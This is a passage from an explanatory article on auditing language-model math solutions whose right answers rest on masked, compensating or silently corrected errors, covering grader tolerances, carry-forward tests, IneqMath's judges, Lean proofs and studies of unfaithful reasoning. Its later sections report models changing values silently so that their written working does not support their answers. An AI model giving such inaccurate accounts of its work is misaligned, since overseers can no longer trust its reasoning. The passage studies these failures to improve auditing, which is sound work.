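*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) uses a tolerance of 5%. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) uses at least 1%. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) uses a main tolerance of 0.2% for engineering problems. The table applies these three percentages to four wrong values. The first and last come from the solutions above, and the other two are invented.

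| Value written | Right value | Error | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5179 (wrong product) | 0.5189 | 0.19% | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| 1,832 (forgotten carry) | 1,842 | 0.54% | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| 289.15 (swapped digits) | 298.15 | 3.0% | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| 3.318 (cube-root sum) | 3.847 | 13.8% | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

If a solver uses 3 for π, an answer proportional to π comes out 4.5% too low, and a grader with a 5% tolerance accepts it. An answer proportional to π² comes out 8.8% too low, so the same grader rejects it.

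Two of these graders also widen the tolerance in some cases. Gull and colleagues allow an error of one unit in the last digit that the model displays, as long as this is no more than 1% of the reference. If the reference is 12.34, an answer of 12.4 is off by 0.06 and passes, because one unit in its last digit is 0.1. An answer of 12.28 is also off by 0.06 but fails, because one unit in its last digit is only 0.01 and the limit is then 0.2% of the reference, about 0.025. The rule avoids penalizing models for sensibly rounding a correct value, but it also allows larger errors in wrong values when the model displays fewer digits.

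The engineering paper widens its tolerance for answers that depend strongly on their inputs. It calculates a sensitivity, κ, which is roughly the percentage change in the answer when the most influential input changes by 1%. The relative tolerance is the larger of 1% and κ × 0.1%. If κ is 50, for example, the tolerance is 5%.

An input that is off by 0.1% moves such an answer by about 5%, so a 5% tolerance allows for small differences in the inputs. But the grader checks only the final number, so it also accepts an error of up to 5% caused by an unrelated slip in the last line of the working.

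Both papers tested whether the choice of tolerance affects how models compare. Gull and colleagues halved and doubled theirs, and no two models with a significant difference in score changed places. In the other paper, no two models changed places when the tolerance was raised to as much as five times its normal size. This is good evidence that the rankings are stable, but little evidence that any single accepted solution is sound, because a wider tolerance can let through masked errors from every model without changing their order.

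Yeadon and colleagues used human judgement instead of a fixed percentage tolerance. They accepted an answer only if it matched the reference to the precision the problem justified, and rejected matches that came from excessive rounding. Their example is an answer of 0.18 against a reference of 0.175. Ordinary rounding turns 0.175 into 0.18, but a value quoted as 0.175 may be as low as 0.1745, which rounds to 0.17.

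### When rounding an approximation is a proof

Approximation is not a fault in itself. If a solver proves that an estimate is within ε of the true value, and no rounding boundary lies within ε of the estimate, then the true value rounds to the same answer as the estimate.

The model in the cube-root problem could have proved its answer with very little arithmetic. Since 1.25³ is about 1.953 and 1.26³ is about 2.0004, ∛2 lies between 1.25 and 1.26. Its square, ∛4, lies between 1.5625 and 1.5876. The sum ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 is therefore between 3.81 and 3.85, so its integer part is 3.

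An infinite sum shows the difference a bound makes. Suppose a question asks for

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

to one decimal place, where the nth term is 1/n². The first ten terms add up to about 1.5498, which rounds to 1.5. With the eleventh term, the total is 1.5580, which rounds to 1.6. The correct answer is 1.6, so a solver who stops after eleven terms gets it right and one who stops after ten gets it wrong. Neither has shown that the remaining terms, of which there are infinitely many, are too small to matter.

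The ten terms are enough if the solver also bounds the rest. Each later term 1/n² is less than 1/(n − 1) − 1/n and more than 1/n − 1/(n + 1). When these differences are added from n = 11 onwards, all but the first fraction cancels, so the remaining terms sum to between 1/11 and 1/10. The full sum is therefore between 1.6406 and 1.6498. Every number in that range rounds to 1.6, which proves the answer, whereas the ten terms without a bound gave 1.5.

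The ten terms are not enough to determine the second decimal, because the range includes numbers that round to 1.64 and numbers that round to 1.65. The true sum is 1.644934…, only 0.000066 below the rounding boundary at 1.645. With these bounds, a solver needs 87 terms to prove that the answer to two decimals is 1.64. Proving the three-decimal answer, 1.645, takes only 34 terms, because the true sum is further from the nearest rounding boundary for three decimals. Rounding that 1.645 again to two decimals would give 1.65, which is wrong.

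Programmers who write mathematical software call this problem the *table maker's dilemma*, after the printed tables of functions used before computers. *The table maker's quantum search* (2026) explains that nobody knows in advance how precisely to calculate a function so that it rounds correctly. In one of its examples, rounding correctly to 24 binary digits takes an approximation accurate to at least 45 digits. *A Novel Approach to Generate Correctly Rounded Math Libraries* (2020) notes that the rounded result can be wrong even if the approximation is arbitrarily close to the true value. *GPU-accelerated generation of correctly-rounded elementary functions* (2012) defines the dilemma as finding a minimum distance between a function's values and the rounding boundaries. Any approximation with an error smaller than that distance will round correctly.

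Without such a minimum, the classical approach is Ziv's method. The program calculates an approximation and a bound on its error. If every value within the bound rounds to the same number, the program returns that number. Otherwise it repeats the calculation with more digits. *Arb* (2016) describes software that makes this easier by tracking error bounds automatically and then testing whether rounding is safe.

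The method never finishes if the true value lies exactly on a boundary. For example, the integer part of

∛(2 + √5) + ∛(2 − √5)

is 1, because the sum is exactly 1. A calculation that is slightly too low gives 0.9999…, with an integer part of 0, and more digits only add more nines. A range around the estimate always includes numbers on both sides of 1. Algebra settles it. If x is the sum, then cubing gives x³ = 4 − 3x, and x = 1 is the only real solution.

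An error bound also covers only the errors it accounts for. The bound of 1/10 on the remainder assumes that the solver added the first ten terms correctly. A mistake in that sum would shift the whole range, and the proof would fail even if the final answer were still correct.

### Guessing an exact answer from its decimals

When a question asks for an exact expression, such as π/6, a solver may calculate a few decimals and recognise the number. This requires a bigger assumption than rounding, because many expressions share the same first few decimals.

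The largest sphere that fits inside a cube fills π/6 of it, or 0.523599. The larger solution of 25x² − 15x + 1 = 0 is (3 + √5)/10, or 0.523607. Both round to 0.5236, so a solver who has only four decimals can't tell which expression is right. Whether a grader will reject a wrong guess depends on its tolerance. The two numbers differ by 0.000008, so the MATH program described earlier, which has a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, would reject one if the other were the correct answer, but a comparison at two decimals would accept it.

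Checking more digits helps expose an error, but different expressions can still agree by coincidence. For example, π⁴ + π⁵ (403.428776) and e⁶ (403.428793) agree to seven significant figures.

The more expressions a solver is willing to consider, the more digits a guess must match to be convincing. There are 10,000 four-decimal numbers between 0 and 1, so if the solver is willing to consider 10,000 expressions with values spread evenly over that range, about one will match any given four decimals by accident. With eight decimals, the expected number of accidental matches falls to 0.0001. A match to eight decimals is then strong evidence for the guess, but it isn't a proof, and the derivation still lacks the step that leads to the expression.

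The guess becomes a proof if the solver can first narrow down the possible answers. Suppose the solver has shown that the answer is a fraction with a denominator of at most 100. Any two different fractions of this kind are at least 1/9,900 (about 0.000101) apart. If the estimate is proved to be within 0.00005 of the answer, the answer lies in a range 0.0001 wide, which can contain only one such fraction. If the answer must be a whole number, as in a counting problem, it is enough to prove that the error is below one half.

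## Auditing one solution line by line

An auditor can find out whether a solution with the right answer contains an error, and why the error did no damage, in four steps:

1. Recompute every equality from the line above it, by hand, with code or with computer algebra, and check that each line uses the right quantities.
2. Mark the first false step.
3. Apply the *carry-forward test*: redo the rest of the derivation correctly, starting from the wrong value, and compare the result with the reference answer.
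4. Record which kind of error it is.

Checking each line against the line above it catches errors that comparison with a correct solution can miss. The solution of 3(x − 2) + 4 = 13 with compensating errors contains the lines 3x + 2 = 13 and 3x = 15. An auditor who compares each line with a correct solution will accept 3x = 15, because it appears there too. But 3x + 2 = 13 leads to 3x = 11, so the step to 3x = 15 is wrong.

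In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) distinguish an error made in a step from an "accumulation error", where the step is valid in itself but rests on an earlier mistake. They had language models check each step against only the earlier steps it depends on, instead of everything before it. This raised the models' accuracy at identifying errors by 6 to 16 percentage points. An auditor should likewise count only the errors made in a step itself, since later steps that follow correctly from a wrong value are part of the same mistake.

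Computer algebra can check most algebraic steps. If a line rewrites an expression, the old form minus the new one should simplify to zero. If a line changes both sides of an equation, the old and new equations should have the same solutions. Here the step from 3x + 2 = 13 to 3x = 15 fails because the first equation gives x = 11/3 and the second gives x = 5.

The carry-forward test redoes the steps after the first error, carrying its result forward. If those steps were all correct in the written solution, redoing them would give the same final answer, which is the reference answer. If redoing them gives a different answer, the written solution must depart from correct working at least once more, and the auditor has to find where.

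If the result does match, the first error was harmless on its own, but later lines may contain other errors. The auditor should finish recomputing the solution and repeat the test for any new error.

| Result of the audit | Kind of error |
|---|---|
| The solution withdraws the false line and continues from a correct one | Openly repaired error |
| The test gives the reference answer, but only because rounding, an integer part, a threshold or the tolerance removes the difference | Masked error |
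| The test gives the reference answer because the answer doesn't depend on the false claim | Immaterial error |
| The test gives a different answer, and a later slip offsets the first | Compensating errors |
| The test gives a different answer, and a later line returns to the right value without explanation | Silent correction |

Mang and colleagues similarly prompt their checking model to explain, when it finds an error, why the solution still reached the correct answer.

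### The counting example

The earlier question about the whole numbers from 1 to 60 that are divisible by 2, 3 or 5 had a faulty solution with the right answer, 44. Written out in full, it might read:

- Multiples of 2, of 3 and of 5: 30 + 20 + 12 = 62
- Multiples of both 2 and 3: 10
- Multiples of both 2 and 5: 6
- Multiples of both 3 and 5: 2
- Total: 62 − 10 − 6 − 2 = 44

The two sums are correct, so checking only the arithmetic finds no error. The auditor also has to recount the multiples. The first false step is the solution's count of two numbers divisible by both 3 and 5. These numbers are the multiples of 15, and there are four of them up to 60.

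To carry the wrong value forward, the auditor keeps the 2 and completes the method correctly. The remaining steps are to subtract the three overlaps and add back the two multiples of 30:

62 − 10 − 6 − 2 + 2 = 46.

The solution has 44, so it must contain another error. Its last line never adds back the multiples of 30. To test this omission alone, the auditor restores the 4 but still doesn't add back the multiples of 30, which gives 62 − 10 − 6 − 4 = 42. Each error alone changes the answer and together they cancel, so they are compensating errors.

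This verdict depends on the labels, because a solver who made no mistakes could combine −4 and +2 into −2 and write the same last line, 62 − 10 − 6 − 2 = 44. From that line alone, the auditor can't tell whether the solver shortened a correct calculation or made two slips.

Models also use wrong quantities in correct sums. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on computer-generated school problems. The generator specifies which quantities each step should use, so a program can check those as well as the arithmetic. In one problem, a salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. If a step needs the number of glands per manatee but uses the number of manatees, the result is still right, but the program rejects the step.

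On the hardest problems, which needed more steps than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid working. In more than half of these faulty derivations, the only fault was using the wrong quantities in a step, so an audit limited to form and arithmetic would have missed it. The models had 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the percentages may not apply to large models.

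### The 0.1112 solution

The solution printed by Lu and colleagues, in which rounding hid a wrong product, contains two calculations:

0.83 × 0.49 + 0.22 × 0.51 = 0.4067 + 0.1112 = 0.5179

0.17 × 0.49 + 0.78 × 0.51 = 0.0833 + 0.3978 = 0.4811

The model then rounded these probabilities to 0.52 and 0.48. That makes eight results to recompute: four products, two sums and two roundings. The only wrong one is 0.22 × 0.51, which the model gave as 0.1112 instead of 0.1122.

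Carrying 0.1112 forward gives 0.4067 + 0.1112 = 0.5179, which rounds to the reference answer, 0.52. No second error is needed to explain the match. The last unrounded value should be 0.5189, so the error is masked by rounding rather than immaterial. The other seven results are correct.

### Looking for a second departure

*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), a paper on which of a model's solutions are useful for training it, gives an example where the carry-forward test fails. Jo is on page 90 of a 210-page book and was on page 60 an hour ago. The problem is to find how many more hours she needs to finish it. The model correctly found that 120 pages remain. It then wrote that she had read 60 − 90 = −30 pages in the past hour, but divided by 30 to get 120 / 30 = 4 hours.

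The subtraction is correct as arithmetic but the wrong way round, because she read 90 − 60 = 30 pages. Carrying −30 forward gives 120 / (−30) = −4 hours. But the model also changed −30 to 30 between one line and the next, so its answer was 4. These lines don't show whether it dropped the sign by accident or corrected the value without saying so.

Some wrong claims can't be carried forward. Yeadon and colleagues describe a question that asked whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model argued that an amplitude falls and answered "down". The answer was correct, because the mute's added mass lowers the frequency. But no valid step leads from the model's claim about amplitude to a claim about frequency, so the auditor can only record that the solution gives no valid argument for its answer.

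### Quick checks and what they miss

Recomputing everything takes time, and several traditional checks are faster. The table applies six of them to the two worked examples.

| Check | 0.1112 solution | Counting solution | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities add up to 1 | Finds the error | Does not apply | Errors that move probability from one outcome to another |
| Casting out nines | Finds the error | Finds nothing | Errors that are multiples of 9, and misplaced decimal points |
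| Parity (odd or even) | Finds nothing | Finds nothing | Errors that are even numbers |
| Units | Does not apply | Does not apply | Wrong numerical factors |
| Limiting or small cases | Finds nothing | Depends on the case | Errors that vanish in the chosen case |
| Order of magnitude | Finds nothing | Finds nothing | Errors too small to change the rough size |

The unrounded probabilities in the 0.1112 solution add up to 0.5179 + 0.4811 = 0.9990, which reveals an error of 0.001 but not where it is. Rounding hides the error, because 0.52 + 0.48 = 1.00. Checking that the probabilities add up to 1 also misses wrong weights that are used consistently. If the model had miscopied 0.49 and 0.51 as 0.48 and 0.52, it would have found 0.5128 and 0.4872, which still add up to 1. And if a solver calculates one probability and subtracts it from 1 to get the other, the total is 1 however wrong the first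 one is.

Casting out nines replaces each whole number with its remainder on division by 9, which is the same as the remainder of its digit sum. For 22 × 51, the remainders are 4 and 6. Their product is 24, which leaves 6. The correct result, 1122, also leaves 6, but 1112 leaves 5 and fails the check. Swapping two digits to get 1212 would leave 6 and pass, as would about one random error in nine.

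A parity check misses the wrong product because 1122 and 1112 are both even. It also misses every sign error on a whole-number term of a sum, because the error changes the total by twice that term, which is always even. One such error led a model to give a determinant as 323 instead of 83, both of which are odd.

A units check would catch an area added to a length, but it would miss a false formula that gives a circle's area as π times the square of the diameter, because the result still has units of area. Testing the limiting case of zero diameter would miss this error too, because the false formula correctly gives zero area.

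Small cases work better for the counting example if the auditor chooses them well. With an upper limit of 10, the faulty method gives 8, which is correct. With an upper limit of 15, it gives 12 instead of 11, because 15 is the first number it counts twice.

If the auditor applies these checks only to the final answer, 44, they cannot reveal an error in the working, because 44 is correct and passes them all. The checks are useful only on intermediate lines, on unrounded values, or on the same method with different inputs.

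### Substituting the answer back

Substituting x = 5 into 3(x − 2) + 4 gives 13, which confirms that 5 is a solution. This check uses only the question and the answer, so it gives the same result for a correct derivation, one with compensating errors, or a guess with no working. It therefore provides no evidence about whether the derivation is correct.

Substitution may confirm only part of an answer. In the Olympiad question about g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x, substituting g(x) = 5x makes both sides equal 25x, which shows that it is a solution but not that it is the only one.

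Substituting the answer into every line of the working is much more informative. In the solution with compensating errors, x = 5 gives:

- 3x − 2 + 4 = 13: the left side is 17, so the line is false.
- 3x + 2 = 13: the left side is 17, so the line is false.
- 3x = 15: the line is true.

The working departs from the right value at the first of these lines and returns to it at the last, so the auditor knows where to look for both slips. Similarly, in the solution with a silent correction, 3x = 11 is false at x = 5 and the next line is true. The method can't detect a line that is true for the right answer but doesn't follow from the line above.

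### Recomputing with a program

The simplest automatic audit redoes every calculation in a solution. *Time to Revist Exact Match* (2025), a study of questions about dates and times, used a text pattern to find the arithmetic operations, then computed the left side of each one and compared it with the result the model had written. Solutions with correct final answers tended to have a higher share of correct calculations.

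Gull and colleagues use a stricter rule for engineering solutions. Their program recalculates each result from the numbers displayed and flags it unless it is correctly rounded to the number of digits shown. It flags 0.92979^(2/3) = 0.95300, because the value is 0.95263, but accepts 0.9526. The rule would also flag 0.1112 as the product of 0.22 and 0.51.

Experts examined 189 of the program's flags and confirmed 171 as real slips, so a flag is usually worth investigating. The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence that the working is correct. When the researchers planted 60 false rules or formulas in sound solutions without changing any numbers, their deterministic checks found none of them.

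### IneqMath: separate judges for separate faults

Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, built an automatic audit for IneqMath, a benchmark of inequality problems. Its test set has 200 problems written by medalists at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each asks for either the best constant in an inequality or the correct sign between two expressions, so a program can compare the answer with a reference.

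The researchers tested 29 models. One language model judge checked the final answer, and four checked the working for conclusions drawn from a few test values, missing arguments, improper approximations and wrong calculations. A solution passed only if all five judges accepted it.

The paper gives full results for 24 of the models. On average, 43.0% of their answers were correct, but only 5.0% of solutions passed all five judges. The most common fault was a missing argument, which occurred in 85.0% of solutions. The approximation judge rejected 26.9% of solutions and the calculation judge 6.8%.

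These shares cover all solutions, including those with wrong answers, so they don't show how many right answers depend on an error. They can also make a model that shows little work look better than it is. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only 5.5% of the problems correctly, yet the judges found no approximation or calculation errors in any of its solutions, probably because many of them reached the limit of 10,000 tokens (pieces of text) before they contained much to check.

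The approximation judge fails any solution that uses a decimal approximation in a further calculation, such as 2.236 for √5 in √5 + 3, even if the result is accurate enough. Its 26.9% figure therefore measures rigour rather than wrong numbers.

The calculation judge uses a language model to pick out the numerical equations in a solution and turn each into a short Python program that compares the two sides. Sheng and colleagues report that the judge found 98% of actual positives (its recall) and that 68% of its positive verdicts were right (its precision).

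"Positive" much more plausibly means "free of errors" than "contains an error", so the 98% would be the share of error-free solutions that the judge passed, rather than the share of faulty ones it caught. Together with the accuracy of 70.9%, that figure fits a sample of 79 solutions, with 47 in one class and 32 in the other. The judge would have flagged 68 of the 79 (86%) if "positive" meant "contains an error", and 11 (14%) if it meant "free of errors". In the main test, it flagged only 6.8% of solutions, which is much closer to the second figure.

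On that reading, the judge accepted 46 of 47 sound solutions but caught only 10 of 32 faulty ones, so the 6.8% figure is probably too low. If the judge was equally accurate in the main test, about 16% of solutions contained a calculation error. This estimate is rough because it depends on only 32 faulty solutions.

The judge's instructions and the printed examples show several ways in which it can miss an error:

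- It accepts any difference below 0.01, so it would pass 0.22 × 0.51 = 0.1112.
- It skips equations written with "≈". One solution gives 3 × 779^(−1/6) ≈ 1.0845, although the value is about 0.989. The approximation judge accepted this solution too.
- It can fail to pick out an equation. It missed 0.4 + 0.0294 + 1.6 = 3.1294, which should be 2.0294.
- It can check the wrong equation. The sample solution for this judge contains 3 + 27/27 + 2/3 = 4, but the sum is 14/3. The sample code leaves out the 2/3, finds that 3 + 1 = 4 and accepts the line.

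Expert readers can also stop too soon. In one printed problem, a, b and c are the sides of a triangle with a + b + c = 3, and the task is to compare a² + b² + c² + 4abc/3 with 13/3. GPT-4o gave the right answer, "greater than or equal to", but wrote (1/2)³ as 1/6 instead of 1/8. The expert comment identifies this mistake and attributes the right answer to coincidence.

The carry-forward test finds another mistake. With 1/6, the model's lower bound should be

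(4/3) × (27/8 − 1/6) = 77/18.

This is slightly less than 13/3, which is 78/18, so the bound no longer proves the inequality. GPT-4o wrote 79/18, which is slightly more than 13/3, and this second error made the argument appear to work despite the first. It then noted that the expression equals 13/3 when a = b = c = 1, which contradicts a lower bound of 79/18.

Later models do better on the benchmark. The highest entry on the IneqMath leaderboard is GPT-5, dated August 2025, with 66.5% of answers correct and 47.0% of solutions accepted by all five judges. About three in ten of its correct answers therefore came with working that failed at least one check, although the calculation judge found no error in 98.0% of its solutions. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so these figures don't describe the strongest current models.

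### What a formal proof rules out

A formal proof checker avoids the need to pick equations out of ordinary text. In Lean, the most widely used one for this purpose, a person or a model writes the statement and its proof in a precise language, and a small program checks every inference. Lean rejects 0.22 × 0.51 = 0.1112, and it rejects a step from 3x + 2 = 13 to 3x = 15. If a proof is complete and adds no assumptions of its own, it cannot depend on errors that cancel out or that rounding hides.

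Models have become good at writing such proofs. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that a system called Seed-Prover proved 243 of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, a standard collection. *IneqAgent* (2026) applies Lean and symbolic computation to inequalities. Its 186 test problems include 74 based on research papers and on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about packing spheres. The system has two hours for each problem, and a problem without a proof counts as a failure. An auditor can't tell from such a failure whether the statement is false or the system just didn't find a proof.

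Lean checks the formal statement, but someone still has to check that it matches the original question. Mukherjee and colleagues describe translating the question into a formal statement as challenging, and note that constructing a proof often assumes a known solution. A translator can leave out a condition, such as x being positive, or prove that a constant works when the question asks for the largest one that does. Lean's conventions can also differ from ordinary arithmetic. For natural numbers, 60 − 90 is 0 and 7 / 2 is 3, because subtraction stops at zero and division discards the remainder.

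The counting example shows how errors can cancel even in a translation into Lean, where "range 60" means the numbers from 0 to 59. A translator who uses it for the numbers from 1 to 60 includes 0 and leaves out 60. Both are divisible by 2, 3 and 5, so the count is still 44, and Lean will accept a correct proof of it. With an upper limit of 49, the same mistake makes the count one too high, because it includes 0 and leaves out 49, which isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Lean would then accept a proof that the count is 36, while the answer to the original question is 35.

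Even a faithful translation into Lean may leave the model's written solution unchecked. Lean can prove that the count is 44 by testing all sixty numbers, without using any of the overlaps that the solution got wrong. Like substituting an answer back, this proof confirms the answer but not the derivation. To audit the derivation, someone has to translate its individual claims as well. Lean would then reject the claim that only two numbers up to 60 are divisible by both 3 and 5.

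## Two lucky slips, or a silent return to the right value?

When the carry-forward test fails, the solution has departed from correct working a second time. Either the model made another slip that happened to cancel the first, or it returned to a right value, which it may have copied from earlier in the text, recalculated without writing the calculation down, or remembered from training.

The working gets the same mark in both cases, because the written steps don't support the answer. But two slips that cancelled once will usually give a wrong answer when the numbers change, while a model that can recalculate the value will probably be right again.

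### What each explanation predicts

| Evidence | Second slip | Return to the right value |
|---|---|---|
| The second false step | A common mistake explains it | Often no common mistake explains it, but it gives exactly the right value |
| Many continuations from the first wrong line | Most end on the wrong answer that the first slip leads to | Many end on the right answer, by different routes |
| The answer with no working | The model does no better than on similar problems | The model often finds the right answer |

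The two faulty solutions of 3(x − 2) + 4 = 13 differ in their second false step. In one, 3x + 2 = 13 becomes 3x = 15, which is what the common mistake of moving a term without changing its sign would give. In the other, 3x = 11 becomes x = 5, and no common division mistake gives that result. Mang and colleagues include a more extreme case in the prompt for their checking model. A wrong equation leads to x = −827, but the next step states the correct value, x = 73, which a slip could produce only if it changed the result by exactly 900.

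An auditor who can run the model can also cut the solution off after its first wrong line and let the model finish it many times. Suppose the first of ten steps is wrong and each of the other nine has a 2% chance of a slip. If the steps are additions and each slip is off by up to 9 in either direction, later slips restore the right total in about 0.9% of continuations. If the steps instead track the sign of a product, any odd number of later slips restores the right sign, which happens in 15% of continuations. Three right answers in 20 continuations would be strong evidence that the model silently returned to the right value in the sum, but no evidence that it did so in the product.

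A false belief that the model applies twice is an exception. The extra factor of (2/n) in the physics solution cancelled for every n, so continuations could keep reaching the right answer without the model silently returning to the right value. The same recognisable mistake would then appear in each continuation.

### Inserting an error on purpose

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* reported an early experiment of this kind in 2024. The researchers took correct solutions to school word problems, changed one number, deleted everything after it and let the same model continue. They checked by hand that each change would alter the final answer if the model carried it forward, so the model could reach the right answer only by departing from the altered working.

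They inserted copying errors, calculation errors and propagated errors into GPT-4's solutions, usually changing a number by 1 to 3. A propagated error changed both a new result and a later use of it, so the wrong value appeared twice. The table pools the results from four sets of problems.

| Inserted error | Right final answer | With visible support | Without clear support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 97.4% | 66.3% | 31.1% |
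| Calculation | 76.8% | 56.9% | 19.9% |
| Propagated | 40.5% | 17.5% | 23.0% |

"With visible support" is broader than "acknowledged" because it includes solutions in which GPT-4 redid the calculation without comment or wrote the right value straight after the wrong one. The last column therefore understates how often the model corrected an error silently.

Chance slips can't explain why recovery rates were this high, or why they depended on how easily the model could find the right value. Finding it was easiest after a copying error, because the correct number was still in the text.

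The size of the error is a sharper test. An accidental slip is less likely to cancel an error of 101 than an error of 1, but all three models in the study recovered more often from the larger error. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Llama-3 70B recovered from 32% of the small errors and 79% of the large ones. Claude 3 Opus recovered from 68% and 90%, and nearly all its recoveries lacked clear support in the text.

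Asking the models to notice and fix mistakes made more of the recoveries visible. For Claude 3 Opus on GSM8K, the rate of recoveries with visible support rose from 3% to 16%, while the rate of those without it fell from 66% to 61%. When a model doesn't mention an error, this is therefore partly due to how it usually writes, which a prompt can change.

### Wrong thinking followed by a right answer

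Reasoning models think at length in writing before answering. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors at the start of this thinking. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. After the inserted line 3 + 4 = 6, the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 concluded in its thinking that she makes $20 a day. Its answer then used 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct amount, $18, without mentioning the change.

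Three versions of DeepSeek-R1 did this on 55%, 74% and 77% of the GSM8K problems, and openly corrected the error on fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from another family, corrected it openly on 43% and silently on 20%. An auditor who saw only the final answer about the ducks would find no mistake, because the working there is complete and correct and the error appears only in the thinking.

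To test whether the models had memorised the answers, the researchers used GPT-5 to rewrite the problems with new numbers and names. The DeepSeek models still recovered silently in more than 68% of cases, so they could do this without having memorised the original answers.

Phan and colleagues also hid the question from the models to test whether they were ignoring the faulty thinking and solving the problem afresh. The largest DeepSeek model still recovered silently in 67% of cases, compared with 74% when the question was included. The researchers conclude that the models do use the faulty thinking. But the faulty line still contains the numbers 3 and 4, so a model can redo the sum from it. The simplest explanation is still that the model recalculates without writing the step down.

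In a further experiment, the researchers found a pattern in the models' internal activity that distinguished runs with a silent recovery from ordinary runs. Strengthening this pattern raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy after an inserted error from 77% to nearly 90%, and weakening it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. This is good evidence that the model's internal activity affects recovery.

However, a model can carry internal signs of an error and still not correct it. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a simple classifier on models' internal activity. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, it would rank the correct one higher about 95% of the time. The models' stated confidence was almost equal, averaging 4.87 out of 5 for correct solutions and 4.55 for incorrect ones. The researchers could not use the internal signal to fix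 the errors.

### When models keep the wrong value

Other experiments had the opposite result. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, had DeepSeek-R1 multiply 38,697,082 by 4,133,991. It correctly found 159,973,388,714,262. They changed one digit of this result, making it 159,973,389,714,262, and gave the working back to the model as its own previous thinking. The model's new working reached the correct last step, but then gave the sum as

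159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082 = 159,973,389,714,262.

The correct sum is the original result, with 388 in place of 389. The model had deviated from correct arithmetic to reach a number already in its context, much as in a silent correction, but this number was wrong. A model may therefore return to a value because it is available, whether or not that value is correct.

Cui and colleagues scored this behaviour from 0.5 (the model resists the false value) to 1 (it adopts it). On six word problems, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao averaged 1, while OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 0.5. Telling DeepSeek-R1 that its earlier thinking was wrong lowered its score only to 0.83. Six problems are too few to rank the models, but they are enough to show that a capable model can adopt a false value.

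Small models are especially likely to carry an error forward. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-4B 100 competition problems with a flawed first step. One step gave the interior angle of a regular polygon with n sides as 180n/(n − 2) degrees instead of 180(n − 2)/n. For a heptagon, the false formula gives 252 degrees, which is impossible for a regular polygon. The model solved 20 of the problems.

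In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They gave each model the start of a GSM8K solution ending in a false result, such as 9 × 4 = 15. The smallest models lost 50–60% of their accuracy, but larger models lost much less. When a right answer follows a wrong step, a silent return to the right value is therefore a more plausible explanation if a large model wrote the solution.

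A model may fail to reach the right answer even when it is told where the error is. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), four open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, solved fewer than 40% of problems when told where the error was. The position of the error matters too. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cites a comparison of seven kinds of interference with models' working, in which early interference did more damage.

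These results are compatible with the high recovery rates above. Recovery depends on whether the model can reach the right value and how strongly the text supports the wrong one. GPT-4's recovery rate roughly halved when the wrong result appeared twice instead of once.

### Silent corrections without inserted errors

The 2024 researchers inserted errors only into problems that the model had already solved, so it was able to reach the right value. Models' own errors tend to fall on problems they find hard. When Phan and colleagues ran their models without inserted errors, the thinking ended on a wrong value but the answer was still right in at most 1.9% of runs. That figure comes from the smallest DeepSeek model on GSM8K, where its thinking ended on a wrong value in 17.5% of runs. It therefore recovered in about 11% of those cases, compared with a silent recovery in 55% of all runs with an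 inserted error. This count leaves out errors that a model corrected before the end of its thinking.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports a direct search of ordinary solutions for mistakes that a later step corrected without comment. The researchers collected solutions from five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to about 23,000 mathematics and physics problems. A language model checked the solutions and flagged between 0% and 2.1% of correct answers, depending on the model that wrote them and the set of problems.

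Some of these flags look doubtful. In one, DeepSeek V3 got a price of −60 for a banana, wrote that a price can't be negative and continued with 60. The model's reason was poor, but it made the change openly. Another flag does look like a silent correction. In that problem, Raj has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left in his basket. GPT-4o used y for the number left and wrote y = 2 × y, but two steps later it wrote y = 2 × 70 = 140.

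The researchers concluded that they had found silent corrections only in problems the models had probably seen in training. They showed that models could recall details of old competition problems, which makes memory a possible but unproven cause of the flagged cases. GPT-4o could have corrected its equation about the bananas just by using the 70 in the question.

The same paper has evidence from repeated samples on problems from the Putnam, a hard university mathematics competition, but it concerns unsound jumps to a right answer rather than silent corrections. Among new solutions to problems with a confirmed jump, 65% contained a jump again, compared with a baseline of 18.8%. Jumps therefore depend heavily on the problem, but this could be because some problems are hard to solve properly but have easily guessed answers. Jumps also occurred on problems from the 2024 competition, which the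 models could not have seen in training.

### Asking for the answer with no working

Mang and colleagues tested whether a model could reach the right answer without writing any steps. They used a version of Qwen3-4B trained with rewards only for correct final answers. They made the model answer immediately, used a search procedure to collect its 64 most likely answers, and checked whether the right one was among them.

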